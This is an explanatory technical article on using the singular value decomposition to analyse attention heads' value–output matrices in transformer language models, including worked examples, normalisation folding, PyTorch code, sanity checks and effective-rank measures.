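# Singular value decomposition of attention value and output matrices in transformer language models

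## Attention heads, value and output matrices, and the singular value decomposition

A transformer language model is a neural network that takes text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece. Components called attention heads carry information from one position in the text to another. Each head has two learned matrices, the value matrix and the output matrix, which together determine what information it carries. The singular value decomposition (SVD) factorises any matrix into pairs of directions, ranked by strength. For the product of a head's value and output matrices, each pair consists of a pattern the head responds to and the pattern it then adds to the model's running state.

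The technique belongs to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out from a trained network's internals what computations it performs. Part of the technique's appeal is that it might help summarise tables too large to read directly. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) wrote out the effect of single heads in very small models as tables from vocabulary items to vocabulary items. With a vocabulary of about 50,000, one such table has about 2.5 billion entries. The researchers had no settled way to summarise it, but they were optimistic that the right matrix decomposition would help, and the SVD is an obvious one to try.

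### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A model first splits its text into tokens, which are whole words, fragments of words or punctuation marks. An embedding matrix then maps each token to a vector, a list of numbers. In GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that interpretability researchers have studied extensively, each vector has 768 numbers.

These vectors pass through a stack of layers (twelve in GPT-2 small). Each layer has an attention block, with several heads running in parallel, followed by a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each position separately. Each block adds its output to the vector at each position, so at any depth the vector is the original embedding plus everything that earlier blocks have added. Elhage and colleagues call this running total the residual stream. It does no processing itself but carries information between blocks, and whatever one block adds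 stays there unless a later block cancels it.

The individual coordinates of the residual stream have no special meaning. Apart from some details of normalisation, the model would behave exactly the same if we rotated the whole 768-dimensional space and every matrix that reads from or writes to it to match. The useful objects are therefore directions, and the SVD suits them because the singular vectors rotate with the space and the singular values do not change.

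After the last layer, the unembedding matrix turns the residual-stream vector into a score for every item in the vocabulary, and the model converts these scores into probabilities. If we ignore normalisation, the vector each head adds contributes separately to the scores, because the residual stream is a sum and the unembedding is linear.

A feature is a property of the input that the model represents, such as a noun being plural or the text being in French. The working assumption in this literature is that a feature corresponds to a direction in the residual stream, and *Talking Heads* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2024) cites earlier work that argues for it. Models may well represent more features than they have dimensions. The superposition hypothesis is that they do so by using directions that are not quite at right angles, which causes some interference. Elhage and colleagues illustrate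 the crowding with a 50-layer model, where at the halfway point the MLP neurons in earlier layers typically outnumber the dimensions of the residual stream by a hundred to one.

### What one attention head computes

The residual-stream vector at position $j$, written $x_j$, is a column of 768 numbers. A head in GPT-2 small computes its output at position $i$ in four steps.

1. It computes a score $x_i^\top W_{QK}\, x_j$ for position $i$ itself and every earlier position $j$. $W_{QK}$ is the query-key (QK) matrix. A function called softmax turns the scores, after division by a constant, into positive attention weights $A_{ij}$ that add up to one.
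2. The value matrix $W_V$, with 64 rows and 768 columns, maps each vector into the head's small internal space: $v_j = W_V x_j$.
3. The head averages these value vectors using the attention weights: $r_i = \sum_j A_{ij} v_j$.
4. The output matrix $W_O$, with 768 rows and 64 columns, maps the average back out, and the head adds $W_O r_i$ to the residual stream at position $i$.

The last three steps collapse into one. $W_V$ and $W_O$ are the same at every position, so they slide out of the sum:

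$$\text{output}_i = W_O \sum_j A_{ij} W_V x_j = (W_O W_V) \sum_j A_{ij} x_j .$$

The product $W_O W_V$ is the OV matrix. The attention weights mix vectors across positions, and the OV matrix then acts on the mixture. Elhage and colleagues made this view standard, though they note that much of the algebra was already implicit or explicit in earlier papers. They leave out biases (constant vectors that a model adds) and layer normalisation (a rescaling of the residual stream before each block), on the grounds that one can fold both into neighbouring weights up to a variable scale factor.

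The OV matrix has 768 rows and 768 columns, but its rank, the number of independent directions its output can take, is at most 64 because everything the head carries has to pass through 64 numbers. At least 704 of the 768 input dimensions therefore have no effect on the matrix's output. Researchers use the OV matrix for analysis, but a running model never forms it because multiplying by a 768 × 768 matrix would waste a great deal of arithmetic.

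In the code of a real model, all the heads in a layer share one large output matrix. The code stacks the heads' averages $r_i$ and multiplies once. Splitting the matrix into one block of columns per head turns the product into a sum with one term for each head, so treating the heads one at a time gives the same result.

The QK matrix and the text together determine where a head attends. The OV matrix, which is the same for every text, determines what the head writes as a result. Elhage and colleagues illustrate this with a thought experiment in which a model runs once to record all its attention weights, then runs again with those weights frozen at the recorded values. If the model has no MLPs or layer normalisation, the next-token scores in the second run are a linear function of the input tokens.

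The division between the QK and OV matrices also causes errors. Suppose a head in a one-layer model helps to complete both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". When the current token is "in" or "at", the QK matrix directs attention back to "keep", and the OV matrix raises the scores of "mind" and "bay". But the OV matrix acts only on the vector for "keep", so it raises both scores whether the current token is "in" or "at". The head therefore also makes "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely. Elhage and colleagues frequently found errors of this kind in their small models.

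### The decomposition and its two readings

Every real matrix $M$ factors as

$$M = U \Sigma V^\top .$$

The columns of $V$ are the right singular vectors $v_1, v_2, \dots$, and the columns of $U$ are the left singular vectors $u_1, u_2, \dots$. The vectors in each set have length one and are perpendicular to each other. $\Sigma$ is zero except on its diagonal, which holds the singular values $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots \ge 0$, together called the spectrum. For each $k$, $M v_k = \sigma_k u_k$. When $M$ is an OV matrix acting on column vectors, it multiplies the input's component along the read direction $v_k$ by $\sigma_k$ and writes the result along the paired write direction $u_k$.

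The same decomposition can be found more concretely by searching for the inputs that $M$ stretches the most. Among all inputs of length one, the most stretched is $v_1$. Its output has length $\sigma_1$ and points along $u_1$. Repeating the search among inputs perpendicular to $v_1$ gives $v_2$, $\sigma_2$ and $u_2$, and the process continues until $M$ maps all remaining inputs to zero. The search only requires the inputs to be perpendicular, but the outputs are perpendicular too. If the first two were not, tilting $v_1$ slightly towards or away from $v_2$ would produce a longer output, so $v_1$ would not be the input that $M$ stretches the most.

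Strang (2016), in *Differential Equations and Linear Algebra, 7.2b*, describes the factorisation geometrically as "rotation times stretch times rotation". First $V^\top$ rotates the space so that the read directions line up with the coordinate axes, then $\Sigma$ stretches or shrinks along each axis, and finally $U$ rotates the axes onto the write directions. A unit sphere of inputs becomes an ellipsoid whose half-axes point along the write directions and have lengths $\sigma_1, \sigma_2, \dots$.

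The second reading multiplies the factors out into a sum:

$$M = \sum_k \sigma_k\, u_k v_k^\top, \qquad M x = \sum_k \sigma_k \,(v_k \cdot x)\, u_k .$$

Each term is a rank-one matrix. The dot product $v_k \cdot x$ measures how much of the read direction is present in $x$, the singular value scales that number, and the head writes $u_k$ multiplied by the result. A head in GPT-2 small has at most 64 such terms. Most work that applies the SVD to attention heads uses this form. Merullo and colleagues examine each term separately, and Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025), in *Beyond Components*, treat each as a direction that could "in principle" support its own sub-function.

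An input that lies along only one read direction activates only the corresponding term of the SVD, so the terms are independent as a matter of algebra. But the SVD produces perpendicular directions for any matrix, and features in superposition are not perpendicular, so a singular vector need not be a feature.

### A worked example

A matrix small enough to do by hand, taken from the textbook chapter *The Singular Value Decomposition (SVD)*, shows all of this. Think of it as the OV matrix of a toy model whose residual stream has only two dimensions:

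$$A = \begin{bmatrix} 3 & 0 \\ 4 & 5 \end{bmatrix}.$$

For an input $x = (a, b)$ the output is $(3a,\ 4a + 5b)$, and its squared length is $9a^2 + (4a+5b)^2 = 25a^2 + 40ab + 25b^2$. If $x$ has length one, then $a^2 + b^2 = 1$ and this simplifies to $25 + 40ab$. The largest possible value is 45, at $a = b = 1/\sqrt{2}$. The smallest is 5, at $a = -b = 1/\sqrt{2}$. So the singular values are $\sqrt{45} \approx 6.71$ and $\sqrt{5} \approx 2.24$ (the eigenvalues of $A$, which are 3 and 5, are different numbers). Putting the two read directions through $A$ gives the write directions:

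$$A\,\frac{(1,1)}{\sqrt2} = \frac{(3,9)}{\sqrt2} = \sqrt{45}\,\frac{(1,3)}{\sqrt{10}}, \qquad A\,\frac{(1,-1)}{\sqrt2} = \frac{(3,-1)}{\sqrt2} = \sqrt{5}\,\frac{(3,-1)}{\sqrt{10}} .$$

| | Read direction | Singular value | Write direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| First pair | (1, 1)/√2 | 6.71 | (1, 3)/√10 |
| Second pair | (1, −1)/√2 | 2.24 | (3, −1)/√10 |

As a sum of rank-one terms, the matrix is

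$$A = \begin{bmatrix} 1.5 & 1.5 \\ 4.5 & 4.5 \end{bmatrix} + \begin{bmatrix} 1.5 & -1.5 \\ -0.5 & 0.5 \end{bmatrix}.$$

The input $x = (3, 1)$ has dot products of 2.83 and 1.41 with the two read directions. Scaling by the singular values turns these into 18.97 and 3.16. Writing those amounts along the two write directions gives $(6, 18)$ and $(3, -1)$, which add up to $(9, 17)$, the same as multiplying $A$ by $x$ directly. The ratio of the first component to the second is two to one along the read directions in the input and six to one along the write directions in the output.

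Continuing with the same numbers, suppose the head attends to two positions, with weight 0.75 on the vector $(4, 1)$ and weight 0.25 on $(0, 1)$. Their weighted average is $(3, 1)$, so the head writes $(9, 17)$. Applying the OV matrix before averaging gives the same result. The matrix sends the two vectors to $(12, 21)$ and $(0, 5)$, and their weighted average is also $(9, 17)$.

The squared entries of $A$ add up to 50, as do its squared singular values, 45 and 5. Keeping only the first term therefore retains 90 per cent of the matrix by this measure, and by the Eckart–Young theorem no other rank-one matrix is closer to $A$. How much each term matters in practice also depends on the inputs the matrix receives.

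The textbook chapter lists the second pair as $(-1, 1)/\sqrt2$ and $(-3, 1)/\sqrt{10}$, with both signs reversed, which is equally correct. Driscoll and Braun's *Singular value decomposition* states that a matrix's singular values are unique but its singular vectors are not. A read direction can always be flipped if its write direction is flipped too. If two singular values are equal, any two perpendicular unit vectors in the plane of their read directions can replace those directions, as long as the write directions change to match. Two programs can therefore return different vectors for the same head and both be correct.

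### Where "rotation" is literal

In the example, with the textbook's signs, $V^\top$ turns the plane clockwise by 45 degrees, $\Sigma$ stretches it by 6.71 along the horizontal axis and 2.24 along the vertical, and $U$ turns the result anticlockwise by 71.6 degrees. $A$ therefore stretches the plane along the two read directions and then turns it anticlockwise by 26.6 degrees. Each write direction is its read direction turned by this angle. The first pair goes from 45 degrees above the horizontal to 71.6 degrees above it, and the second goes from 45 degrees below to 18.4 degrees below. With the signs in the table, $U$ and $V$ each contain a reflection, but the reflections cancel and the net turn is the same.

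This works only if the matrix is square, has full rank, and has a positive determinant. The determinant of $A$ is 15, and swapping its two columns changes the determinant to −15. The singular values and write directions stay the same, but the map now includes a reflection that no choice of signs can remove.

A real OV matrix is square but far from full rank. The SVD of a GPT-2 small head gives at most 64 meaningful read directions and as many write directions. Software that returns complete 768 × 768 matrices for $U$ and $V$ fills the remaining columns with arbitrary perpendicular vectors, so a "rotation" computed from those matrices is largely an artefact of the filling.

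The attention head maps one 64-dimensional subspace onto another. It discards every part of the input that is perpendicular to its read directions and stretches what remains. It then carries the space spanned by the read directions onto the space spanned by the write directions, preserving the lengths and angles that the stretch produced. These two spaces may coincide, overlap in part, or have no direction in common, since 768 dimensions leave room for both. No single angle, such as 26.6 degrees, can describe the relation between them.

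### Column vectors and row vectors

Everything above treats a residual-stream vector as a column, with matrices acting from the left, as Elhage and colleagues do. Much of the literature and most code instead use row vectors, with matrices acting from the right. Ahmad and colleagues, for example, write $x W_V W_O$, with the value matrix first. Merullo and colleagues mention in a footnote that TransformerLens, a widely used research library, also multiplies in that order. In their implementation, the direction a head writes is therefore the right singular vector.

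The row-vector product is the transpose of the column-vector one, and transposing a matrix swaps its left and right singular vectors.

| Convention | What the head writes for input $x$ | Read direction | Write direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Column vectors | $W_O W_V\, x$ | right singular vector | left singular vector |
| Row vectors | $x\, W_V W_O$ | left singular vector | right singular vector |

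Mixing up the conventions is easy to do and hard to notice, because the singular values are the same either way. In the two-by-two example, it would give $(1, 3)/\sqrt{10}$ as the top read direction instead of $(1, 1)/\sqrt2$, an error of 26.6 degrees. In a real head the two vectors may be unrelated. A reliable test is to pass the supposed read direction through the model's own value and output steps, with biases switched off, and check that the result is the supposed write direction multiplied by the singular value.

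Each head has a two-number label giving its layer and its position in that layer, both counted from zero, so head 9.9 is the tenth head in the tenth layer. Merullo and colleagues add a third number for the singular pair, also counted from zero, so 8.6.2 is the third-strongest pair of head 8.6.

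## Choosing and preparing the matrix to decompose

An analyst can decompose the value matrix $W_V^h$ of head $h$, its output matrix $W_O^h$ or their product, the OV matrix $M_h = W_O^h W_V^h$, and can also combine all the heads in a layer. The singular vectors mean something different in each case. The sizes in this table are for GPT-2 small, which has twelve heads per layer.

| Matrix | Size | What its SVD describes |
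|---|---|---|
| Value matrix $W_V$ | 64 × 768 | what the head can read, with strengths that depend on its internal coordinates |
| Output matrix $W_O$ | 768 × 64 | where the head can write, with the same dependence |
| OV matrix $M_h$ | 768 × 768 | which input patterns the head turns into which outputs, and how strongly |
| All $M_h$ side by side | 768 × 9,216 | the directions that the heads of the layer write most strongly as a group |
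| All $M_h$ on top of each other | 9,216 × 768 | the patterns that the heads of the layer respond to most strongly as a group |
| Sum of all $M_h$ | 768 × 768 | what the layer would write if every head attended identically |

The sum is easy to compute by accident. Code typically stores the twelve value matrices as one 768 × 768 array and the twelve output matrices as another, and multiplying the two arrays gives $\sum_h M_h$. But the layer applies attention weights between the value and output matrices, and each head has its own weights. If $\bar x_h$ is the weighted average of residual-stream vectors for head $h$, the layer outputs $\sum_h M_h \bar x_h$, apart from biases. The summed matrix gives this output in general only if all the averages are the same.

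Suppose two heads have OV matrices $M$ and $-M$. Their sum is zero, so all its singular values are zero. But if one head attends to "Paris" and the other to "London", their combined output is $M$ times the difference between the vectors at those two positions.

Placing the matrices side by side or on top of each other requires no assumption about attention, but a singular vector then no longer belongs to one head. A strong write direction of the wide matrix might come from one head writing a lot or from twelve heads each writing a little. The right matrix for studying what a particular head does is its own OV matrix.

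### Why one factor is not enough

The value and output matrices are not unique. Take any invertible 64 × 64 matrix $A$, replace $W_V$ with $A W_V$, and replace $W_O$ with $W_O A^{-1}$. For every input,

$$(W_O A^{-1})(A W_V)\,\bar x = W_O W_V\, \bar x .$$

The attention weights depend only on the QK matrix and the residual stream, so they stay the same too, and the model computes the same function. If the head has a value bias $b_V$, it becomes $A b_V$. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2026) describes this freedom and restates an earlier theorem that gives the converse. For attention without rotary position encoding, and outside a negligible set of special cases, two sets of weights that compute the same function can differ only by such changes, the corresponding changes to queries and keys, and the order of the heads.

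The spectra of the two factors do change. In a toy head with two dimensions, let $W_V$ and $W_O$ both be the identity, and let $A = \mathrm{diag}(10,\ 0.1)$. Multiplying $W_V$ by $A$ and $W_O$ by $A^{-1}$ gives a value matrix of $\mathrm{diag}(10,\ 0.1)$ and an output matrix of $\mathrm{diag}(0.1,\ 10)$. Their product is still the identity, so the head still treats both coordinates alike. But the singular values of the value matrix have changed from (1, 1) to (10, 0.1), which would wrongly suggest that the head reads the first coordinate a hundred times more strongly than the second.

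The same holds for any $W_V$ with full rank. The matrix $(W_V W_V^\top)^{-1/2}\, W_V$ has perpendicular rows of length one, and multiplying it from the left by any rotation and then by any positive diagonal matrix gives a valid replacement for $W_V$. By choosing $A$, we can therefore give the value matrix any 64 positive singular values and any perpendicular set of read directions within the same 64-dimensional space, which stays fixed. An analyst can use $W_V$ alone to find which part of the residual stream a head can read, but needs the OV matrix to rank directions within it.

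A change of coordinates is harmless here if $A$ is a rotation, because the singular values of both factors and the read directions of $W_V$ stay the same. *GaugeQuant* (2026) uses this freedom to look for coordinates in which a model degrades less when its weights are stored at low precision.

Common compression methods also change coordinates. They move scale from one weight matrix to another, or rotate internal representations, without changing what the model computes (Kim, 2026, *Same Function, Different Gradients*). Kim studies how these changes affect gradients, which researchers use to rank heads by importance. In one classifier, two equivalent sets of weights gave rankings that disagreed on four of the 22 heads to remove. After pruning, one version had 50.92 per cent accuracy and the other 94.84 per cent.

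TransformerLens has an experimental option, off by default, that removes the ambiguity by choosing one standard factorisation. The *transformer_lens.HookedTransformer* documentation calls values "somewhat arbitrary intermediate terms". In the column convention, the option takes the SVD of the OV matrix, $U \Sigma V^\top$, and sets $W_O = U$ and $W_V = \Sigma V^\top$. Every singular value of $W_O$ is then one, and $W_V$ has the same nonzero singular values as the OV matrix.

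### How weight decay balances the factors

Training favors some choices of $A$ over others. Most language models are trained with weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. In its simplest form, this amounts to adding the penalty $\frac{\lambda}{2}(\|W_O\|^2 + \|W_V\|^2)$ to the loss, where $\|\cdot\|^2$ is the sum of squared entries. Equivalent pairs of factors can have different penalties. In the toy example, the squared entries add up to 4 before the change of coordinates and 200.02 after.

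Kobayashi, Akram and von Oswald (2024), in *Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers*, prove that wherever the penalised loss is stationary, the two factors are balanced:

$$W_O^\top W_O = W_V W_V^\top .$$

The proof is short. Let $G$ be the gradient of the unpenalised loss with respect to the OV matrix. At a stationary point,

$$G W_V^\top + \lambda W_O = 0, \qquad W_O^\top G + \lambda W_V = 0 .$$

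Multiplying the left equation by $W_O^\top$ from the left and the right equation by $W_V^\top$ from the right produces the term $W_O^\top G W_V^\top$ in both, so the remaining terms must be equal.

When the factors are balanced, decomposing $W_V$ alone would cause no error, because its right singular vectors are the read directions of the OV matrix, in the same order, and its singular values are the square roots of the OV matrix's.

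Real training only approximates this. Kobayashi and colleagues show that with weight decay, the imbalance shrinks exponentially under gradient flow, an idealisation of training with infinitely small steps, as long as the weights stay bounded. Without weight decay, gradient flow preserves the imbalance present at initialisation. *Transformative or Conservative?* (2025) connects most conserved quantities of this sort to invariances of the network, and shows that with weight decay these quantities vanish at the optimum.

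The guarantee is weaker for AdamW, a standard optimiser for language models, and the stationary points match those of the penalised loss only under simplifying assumptions. Kobayashi and colleagues therefore trained a two-layer transformer with AdamW on a recall task. The imbalance still vanished, and it vanished faster with stronger weight decay.

They also examined Llama 2 7B. In the first head of each layer, the squared length of each row of $W_V$ mostly matched that of the corresponding column of $W_O$. Across all heads, the sum of the OV matrix's singular values was almost equal to half the summed squared entries of the two factors. The second result is stronger evidence that the factors are balanced, because exact equality is possible only if they are.

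Kim gives a rough idea of the remaining imbalance elsewhere. In eight public models, equalising the overall sizes of paired projections required scale factors between 0.837 and 1.077. But two projections can have the same overall size and still be badly out of balance in individual directions, as in the toy example.

Comparing the 64 × 64 matrices $W_O^\top W_O$ and $W_V W_V^\top$ shows how well balanced a particular head is. The comparison should use the weights as stored, because weight decay acts on those and the folding described next changes $W_V$. Even for a well-balanced head, there is little reason to rely on the spectrum of one factor, because the exact SVD of the OV matrix takes little compute.

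### Folding in normalisation and biases

In GPT-2, the layer normalisation before each attention block (LayerNorm) subtracts the mean of the 768 coordinates, rescales the result, multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain, and adds a learned bias. Writing $g$ for the gain, $b$ for the bias, $n = 768$ and $P = I - \frac1n \mathbf 1 \mathbf 1^\top$ for the matrix that subtracts the mean, the value vector is

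$$v = \frac{\sqrt n}{\|Px\|}\; W_V\, \mathrm{diag}(g)\, P\, x \;+\; W_V b + b_V .$$

Everything except the factor $\sqrt n / \|Px\|$ is a fixed matrix or a constant, so the matrix can be prepared in four steps. *Further comments*, a set of notes on TransformerLens, derives these steps in the row convention.

1. Add $W_V b$ to the value bias, using the original $W_V$.
2. Fold in the gain by multiplying each column of $W_V$ by the corresponding entry of $g$.
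3. Subtract from each row of $W_V$ its mean, and from each column of $W_O$ its mean.
4. Add $W_O b_V$ for every head to the layer's output bias, and set the value biases to zero.

Leaving out the gain can change the read directions substantially. The matrix from the worked example has rows (3, 0) and (4, 5). If the normalisation layer has gain (2, 1), the folded matrix has rows (6, 0) and (8, 5). Its singular values are 10.83 and 2.77 instead of 6.71 and 2.24. Its top read direction is 23.4 degrees above the horizontal instead of 45 degrees.

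The third step, centring, removes the direction in which all 768 coordinates change by the same amount. Moving along this direction has no effect downstream, because every component that reads the residual stream applies LayerNorm first, which subtracts the mean. Without centring, singular vectors can point partly along this direction. The gain has to be applied to the matrix before centring because LayerNorm subtracts the mean before it multiplies by the gain. In the reverse order, the resulting matrix still responds to the mean.

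Many newer models use RMSNorm, which rescales and applies a gain but does not subtract the mean or add a bias. The first and third steps therefore do not apply to these models. The mean is an ordinary direction that the model may use, and centring the weights would change what the model computes.

The remaining factor, $\sqrt n / \|Px\|$, varies by position, so no fixed matrix can absorb it. Because it is a single number at each position, we can count it as part of the attention weight. The OV matrix then acts on vectors that the normalisation has rescaled to length $\sqrt{768} \approx 27.7$, or on averages of them. A singular value of 1 therefore does not mean that the head copies a component of the residual stream at its original size. *Further comments* recommends treating the factor as a constant for most purposes, but considering it more carefully when the circuit under study contributes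 a substantial fraction of the residual stream's length.

The fourth step moves the value bias's contribution into the layer's output bias. This doesn't change the result because a head's attention weights add up to one, so its value bias contributes the same vector $W_O b_V$ whatever the head attends to. The OV matrix then represents only the part of the head's output that depends on the text.

Ahmad and colleagues instead keep the biases inside the matrix. They append a constant 1 to the input and give each of the $H$ heads in a layer an equal share of the output bias. In the column convention their augmented matrix is

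$$M_{\text{aug}} = \Big[\; W_O b_V + \tfrac1H b_O \;\Big|\; W_O W_V \;\Big],$$

with 768 rows and 769 columns in GPT-2 small. They report a rank of 65, one more than the head's internal space allows. The value bias is not the reason, since $W_O b_V$ is a combination of the columns of $W_O$, as is every column of $W_O W_V$. The output bias never passes through the head's 64 internal numbers, and will generally point outside the space that the head can write to. Its share adds the extra dimension.

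The augmented matrix computes a head's full output in a single multiplication, which suits the experiments Ahmad and colleagues ran with it. It is less suitable for interpreting singular directions. The output bias belongs to the layer, so dividing it equally between heads is only a convention. The size of the appended constant is also arbitrary, since appending 10 instead of 1 and dividing the first column by 10 gives the same outputs but generally a different SVD. A large bias can also dominate a singular pair, which then depends little on the text.

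### Computing the decomposition through a small core

Building the full 768 × 768 matrix and decomposing it works, but wastes most of the effort on directions that the head ignores. The cheaper method uses the QR factorisation, which writes a tall matrix as a matrix with perpendicular columns of length one multiplied by a small triangular matrix. Let $W_O = Q_O R_O$ and $W_V^\top = Q_V R_V$. Then

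$$W_O W_V = Q_O\,(R_O R_V^\top)\,Q_V^\top .$$

The core $R_O R_V^\top$ is only 64 × 64. If its SVD is $U' \Sigma V'^\top$, the write directions are the columns of $Q_O U'$, the read directions are the columns of $Q_V V'$, and $\Sigma$ holds the singular values of the OV matrix. Multiplying by $Q_O$ or $Q_V$ preserves lengths and angles, so the result is an exact SVD of the OV matrix.

In PyTorch, with $W_V$ as a 64 × 768 array and $W_O$ as a 768 × 64 array:

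```
W_V, W_O = W_V.double(), W_O.double()
Q_O, R_O = torch.linalg.qr(W_O)
Q_V, R_V = torch.linalg.qr(W_V.T)
U, S, Vh = torch.linalg.svd(R_O @ R_V.T)
write = Q_O @ U        # column k is write direction k
read  = Q_V @ Vh.T     # column k is read direction k
```

TransformerLens stores both arrays the other way round, so transpose them first.

The number of operations in a full SVD grows with $768^3$, about 453 million, whereas for each QR factorisation it grows with $768 \times 64^2$, about 3 million. The QR method also returns only the 64 meaningful pairs. *Scaled Idempotence in Transformer Attention* (Feng and Li, 2026) uses the same factorisation to compare what heads read with what they write. It surveys 15,936 heads in models with up to 235 billion parameters, using small matrices in double precision throughout.

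### Shared values, compressed values and rotary positions

In GPT-2 every head has its own value matrix. Many recent models use grouped-query attention, in which several heads share one key matrix and one value matrix but have separate output matrices. Each head still has its own OV matrix, $W_O^h W_V$, and the preparation is the same, except that one QR factorisation of $W_V$ is enough for the whole group. All the heads in a group read from the same space because they share $W_V$, so an overlap between their read spaces is not evidence that training gave them similar roles. Their read directions and singular values can still differ, because these also depend on the output matrix.

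The freedom to change coordinates now belongs to the group. Scaling the shared value matrix by $c$ requires dividing the output matrix of every head in the group by $c$, as *Same Function, Different Trajectory* (2026) sets out, and *GaugeQuant* has the corresponding rule for rotations. Weight decay also acts on the group as a whole. Repeating the derivation above with a shared value matrix gives

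$$\sum_h W_O^{h\top} W_O^h = W_V W_V^\top .$$

So even ideal training does not balance the value matrix against any single head's output matrix. This makes the spectrum of $W_V$ a poorer guide to an individual head than in a model whose heads do not share value matrices.

DeepSeek-V2 and DeepSeek-V3 compress values further with multi-head latent attention. A matrix $W_D$, shared by all heads in a layer, maps each residual-stream vector to a shorter latent vector, and each head applies its own matrix $W_U^h$ to get its values. The effective value matrix is $W_U^h W_D$, and the OV matrix is $W_O^h W_U^h W_D$. Decomposing $W_U^h$ alone would give directions in the latent space, not the residual stream. There is also an RMSNorm between $W_D$ and $W_U^h$. Its gain folds into $W_U^h$ as before, but its rescaling adds another factor that varies with position.

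Rotary position encoding, which most current models use, needs no adjustment. It rotates queries and keys by angles that depend on their positions, so that attention scores depend on the distance between tokens, but it does not rotate values. Tran and colleagues explain that the position-dependent rotation between the query and key matrices rules out most changes of coordinates there, while the value and output matrices still multiply directly. The OV matrix and its SVD are therefore the same at every distance.

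The type of position encoding still affects what the directions can mean. GPT-2 adds a position vector to each token's embedding, so position information enters the residual stream and a read direction can respond to it. Rotary encoding applies position only to queries and keys.

### Checks that expose errors

The first check is to pass a random vector through $W_V$ and then $W_O$, and compare the result with the sum of the 64 rank-one terms applied to the same vector. In double precision the relative difference should be around $10^{-15}$. This check catches transposed factors, which are easy to miss because the core is square, so a wrong transpose doesn't cause a size error. PyTorch's `torch.linalg.svd` returns $V^\top$, with one read vector per row, while the older `torch.svd` returns $V$. TransformerLens' documentation writes the product as `U @ S @ Vh.T`, so its `Vh` has the vectors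 in its columns.

An SVD can perfectly reconstruct the wrong matrix. Forgetting the gain, or pairing a head with another group's value matrix, still gives a matrix of the right size and rank. To catch these mistakes, you can run the model on a real text and record the residual stream before an attention block, the block's attention weights, and its output. You then normalise the residual stream vectors without the gain or bias, average them using each head's attention weights, multiply each average by that head's OV matrix, and add the results and the output bias. The total should match the block's recorded output, apart from the mean if the output weights have been centred and the recorded output has not.

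The rank should equal the head's internal dimension, or one more for the augmented matrix. Feng and Li count a singular value as non-zero if it exceeds the product of the largest singular value, the matrix's longer dimension and the machine precision. By this standard, all 14,608 value and output factors in nine models had full rank. The smallest ratio they found of a factor's lowest singular value to its highest was $2.63 \times 10^{-4}$. If both factors of one head had ratios this small, the ratio for their product could be as low as $7 \times 10^{-8}$, well under the threshold of about $9 \times 10^{-5}$ for a matrix of GPT-2 small's width in single precision. A rank below 64 in single precision may therefore be a rounding effect, so the calculation is worth repeating in double precision.

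The sign of each singular pair is arbitrary, so it helps to pick a convention, such as making the largest entry of each write direction positive and flipping the read direction to match. When comparing two runs, taking the absolute value of the dot product between corresponding vectors keeps a sign change from looking like complete disagreement.

Results can still differ after the signs are fixed. The documentation for TransformerLens's `SVDInterpreter` warns that numerical instability makes results inconsistent across devices. Singular vectors with nearly equal singular values are especially sensitive to rounding. The documentation also says that the library's default settings do not reproduce the original blog post on the method very well. By default, the library folds in the normalisation, centres the weights that write to the residual stream, centres the unembedding and moves the value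 biases. The loading function `from_pretrained_no_processing` does none of this. The two ways of loading a model therefore give different matrices under the same names, and readers can reproduce a published singular vector only if they are told which one was used.

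## Reading the singular value spectrum from layer to layer

The prepared OV matrix of a head in GPT-2 small has 64 non-zero singular values. Plotted in descending order, they form a curve whose shape shows how evenly the head scales the patterns it reads. Comparing these curves takes little compute and is a useful way to survey all the heads in a model, but the curves are easy to overinterpret.

### Flat, steep and outlier-dominated spectra

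In a flat spectrum the singular values are nearly equal, so the head copies everything in its 64-dimensional read space at about the same strength. The individual singular vectors are then unstable, because changing the matrix by $\epsilon$ can turn a singular vector by an angle of roughly $\epsilon$ divided by the gap to the nearest other singular value.

In a steep spectrum, the values fall steadily over a wide range. The head amplifies some patterns many times more than others, and dropping the weakest terms barely changes the matrix.

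An outlier-dominated spectrum has one or a few singular values far above the rest, which researchers call the bulk. The singular vectors of a well-separated outlier are stable, even when those of the bulk are not.

The spectra of real heads mix these shapes. *Single-Head Attention in High Dimensions* lists low-rank collapse, deformed bulks and isolated outliers among the patterns in trained attention weights. It also derives the full spectrum, including outliers, of a trained QK matrix for a simplified head on synthetic data.

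An outlier may not correspond to a feature a person would recognise. In *Demystifying Singular Defects in Large Language Models*, Wang, Zhang and Salzmann (2025) studied tokens whose residual-stream vectors are abnormally long. They approximated each whole module with a matrix and found that the matrix's leading right singular vector triggers these tokens.

### Three measures of effective rank

Researchers often reduce a spectrum to one number that estimates how many directions matter. Three common choices are

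$$\text{stable rank} = \frac{\sum_k \sigma_k^2}{\sigma_1^2}, \qquad \text{participation ratio} = \frac{\big(\sum_k \sigma_k^2\big)^2}{\sum_k \sigma_k^4},$$

$$\text{entropy-based effective rank} = \exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k \ln p_k\Big), \qquad p_k = \frac{\sigma_k}{\sum_j \sigma_j}.$$

The entropy-based measure comes from Roy and Vetterli. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Muon* (2026) notes that it lies between 1 and the rank, and equals the rank when all the non-zero singular values are equal. The other two measures also have these properties.

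The two-by-two matrix from the worked example has squared singular values of 45 and 5. Its stable rank is 50/45, or 1.11, and its participation ratio is 2,500/2,050, or 1.22. The entropy-based measure uses the unsquared values, 6.71 and 2.24, which are 0.75 and 0.25 of their sum, and gives 1.75. The second direction therefore adds only 0.11 to the stable rank but 0.75 to the entropy-based measure.

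The stable rank is never the largest of the three measures, and the entropy-based measure is never the smallest. They differ mainly because they treat small singular values differently. Squaring the values makes small ones count for less, and the stable rank then divides the sum of the squares by the largest square. Some researchers compute the entropy from squared singular values instead, which would give 1.38 here.

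The choice can reverse a comparison between two heads, as these made-up spectra of 64 values show.

| Spectrum | Stable rank | Participation ratio | Entropy-based effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| All values equal | 64 | 64 | 64 |
| Exponential fall from 10 to 0.6 | 11.7 | 22.3 | 48.2 |
| One value of 10, the rest equal to 1 | 1.6 | 2.6 | 53.3 |

By stable rank, the head with the outlier uses far fewer directions than the exponential one. By the entropy-based measure, it uses more.

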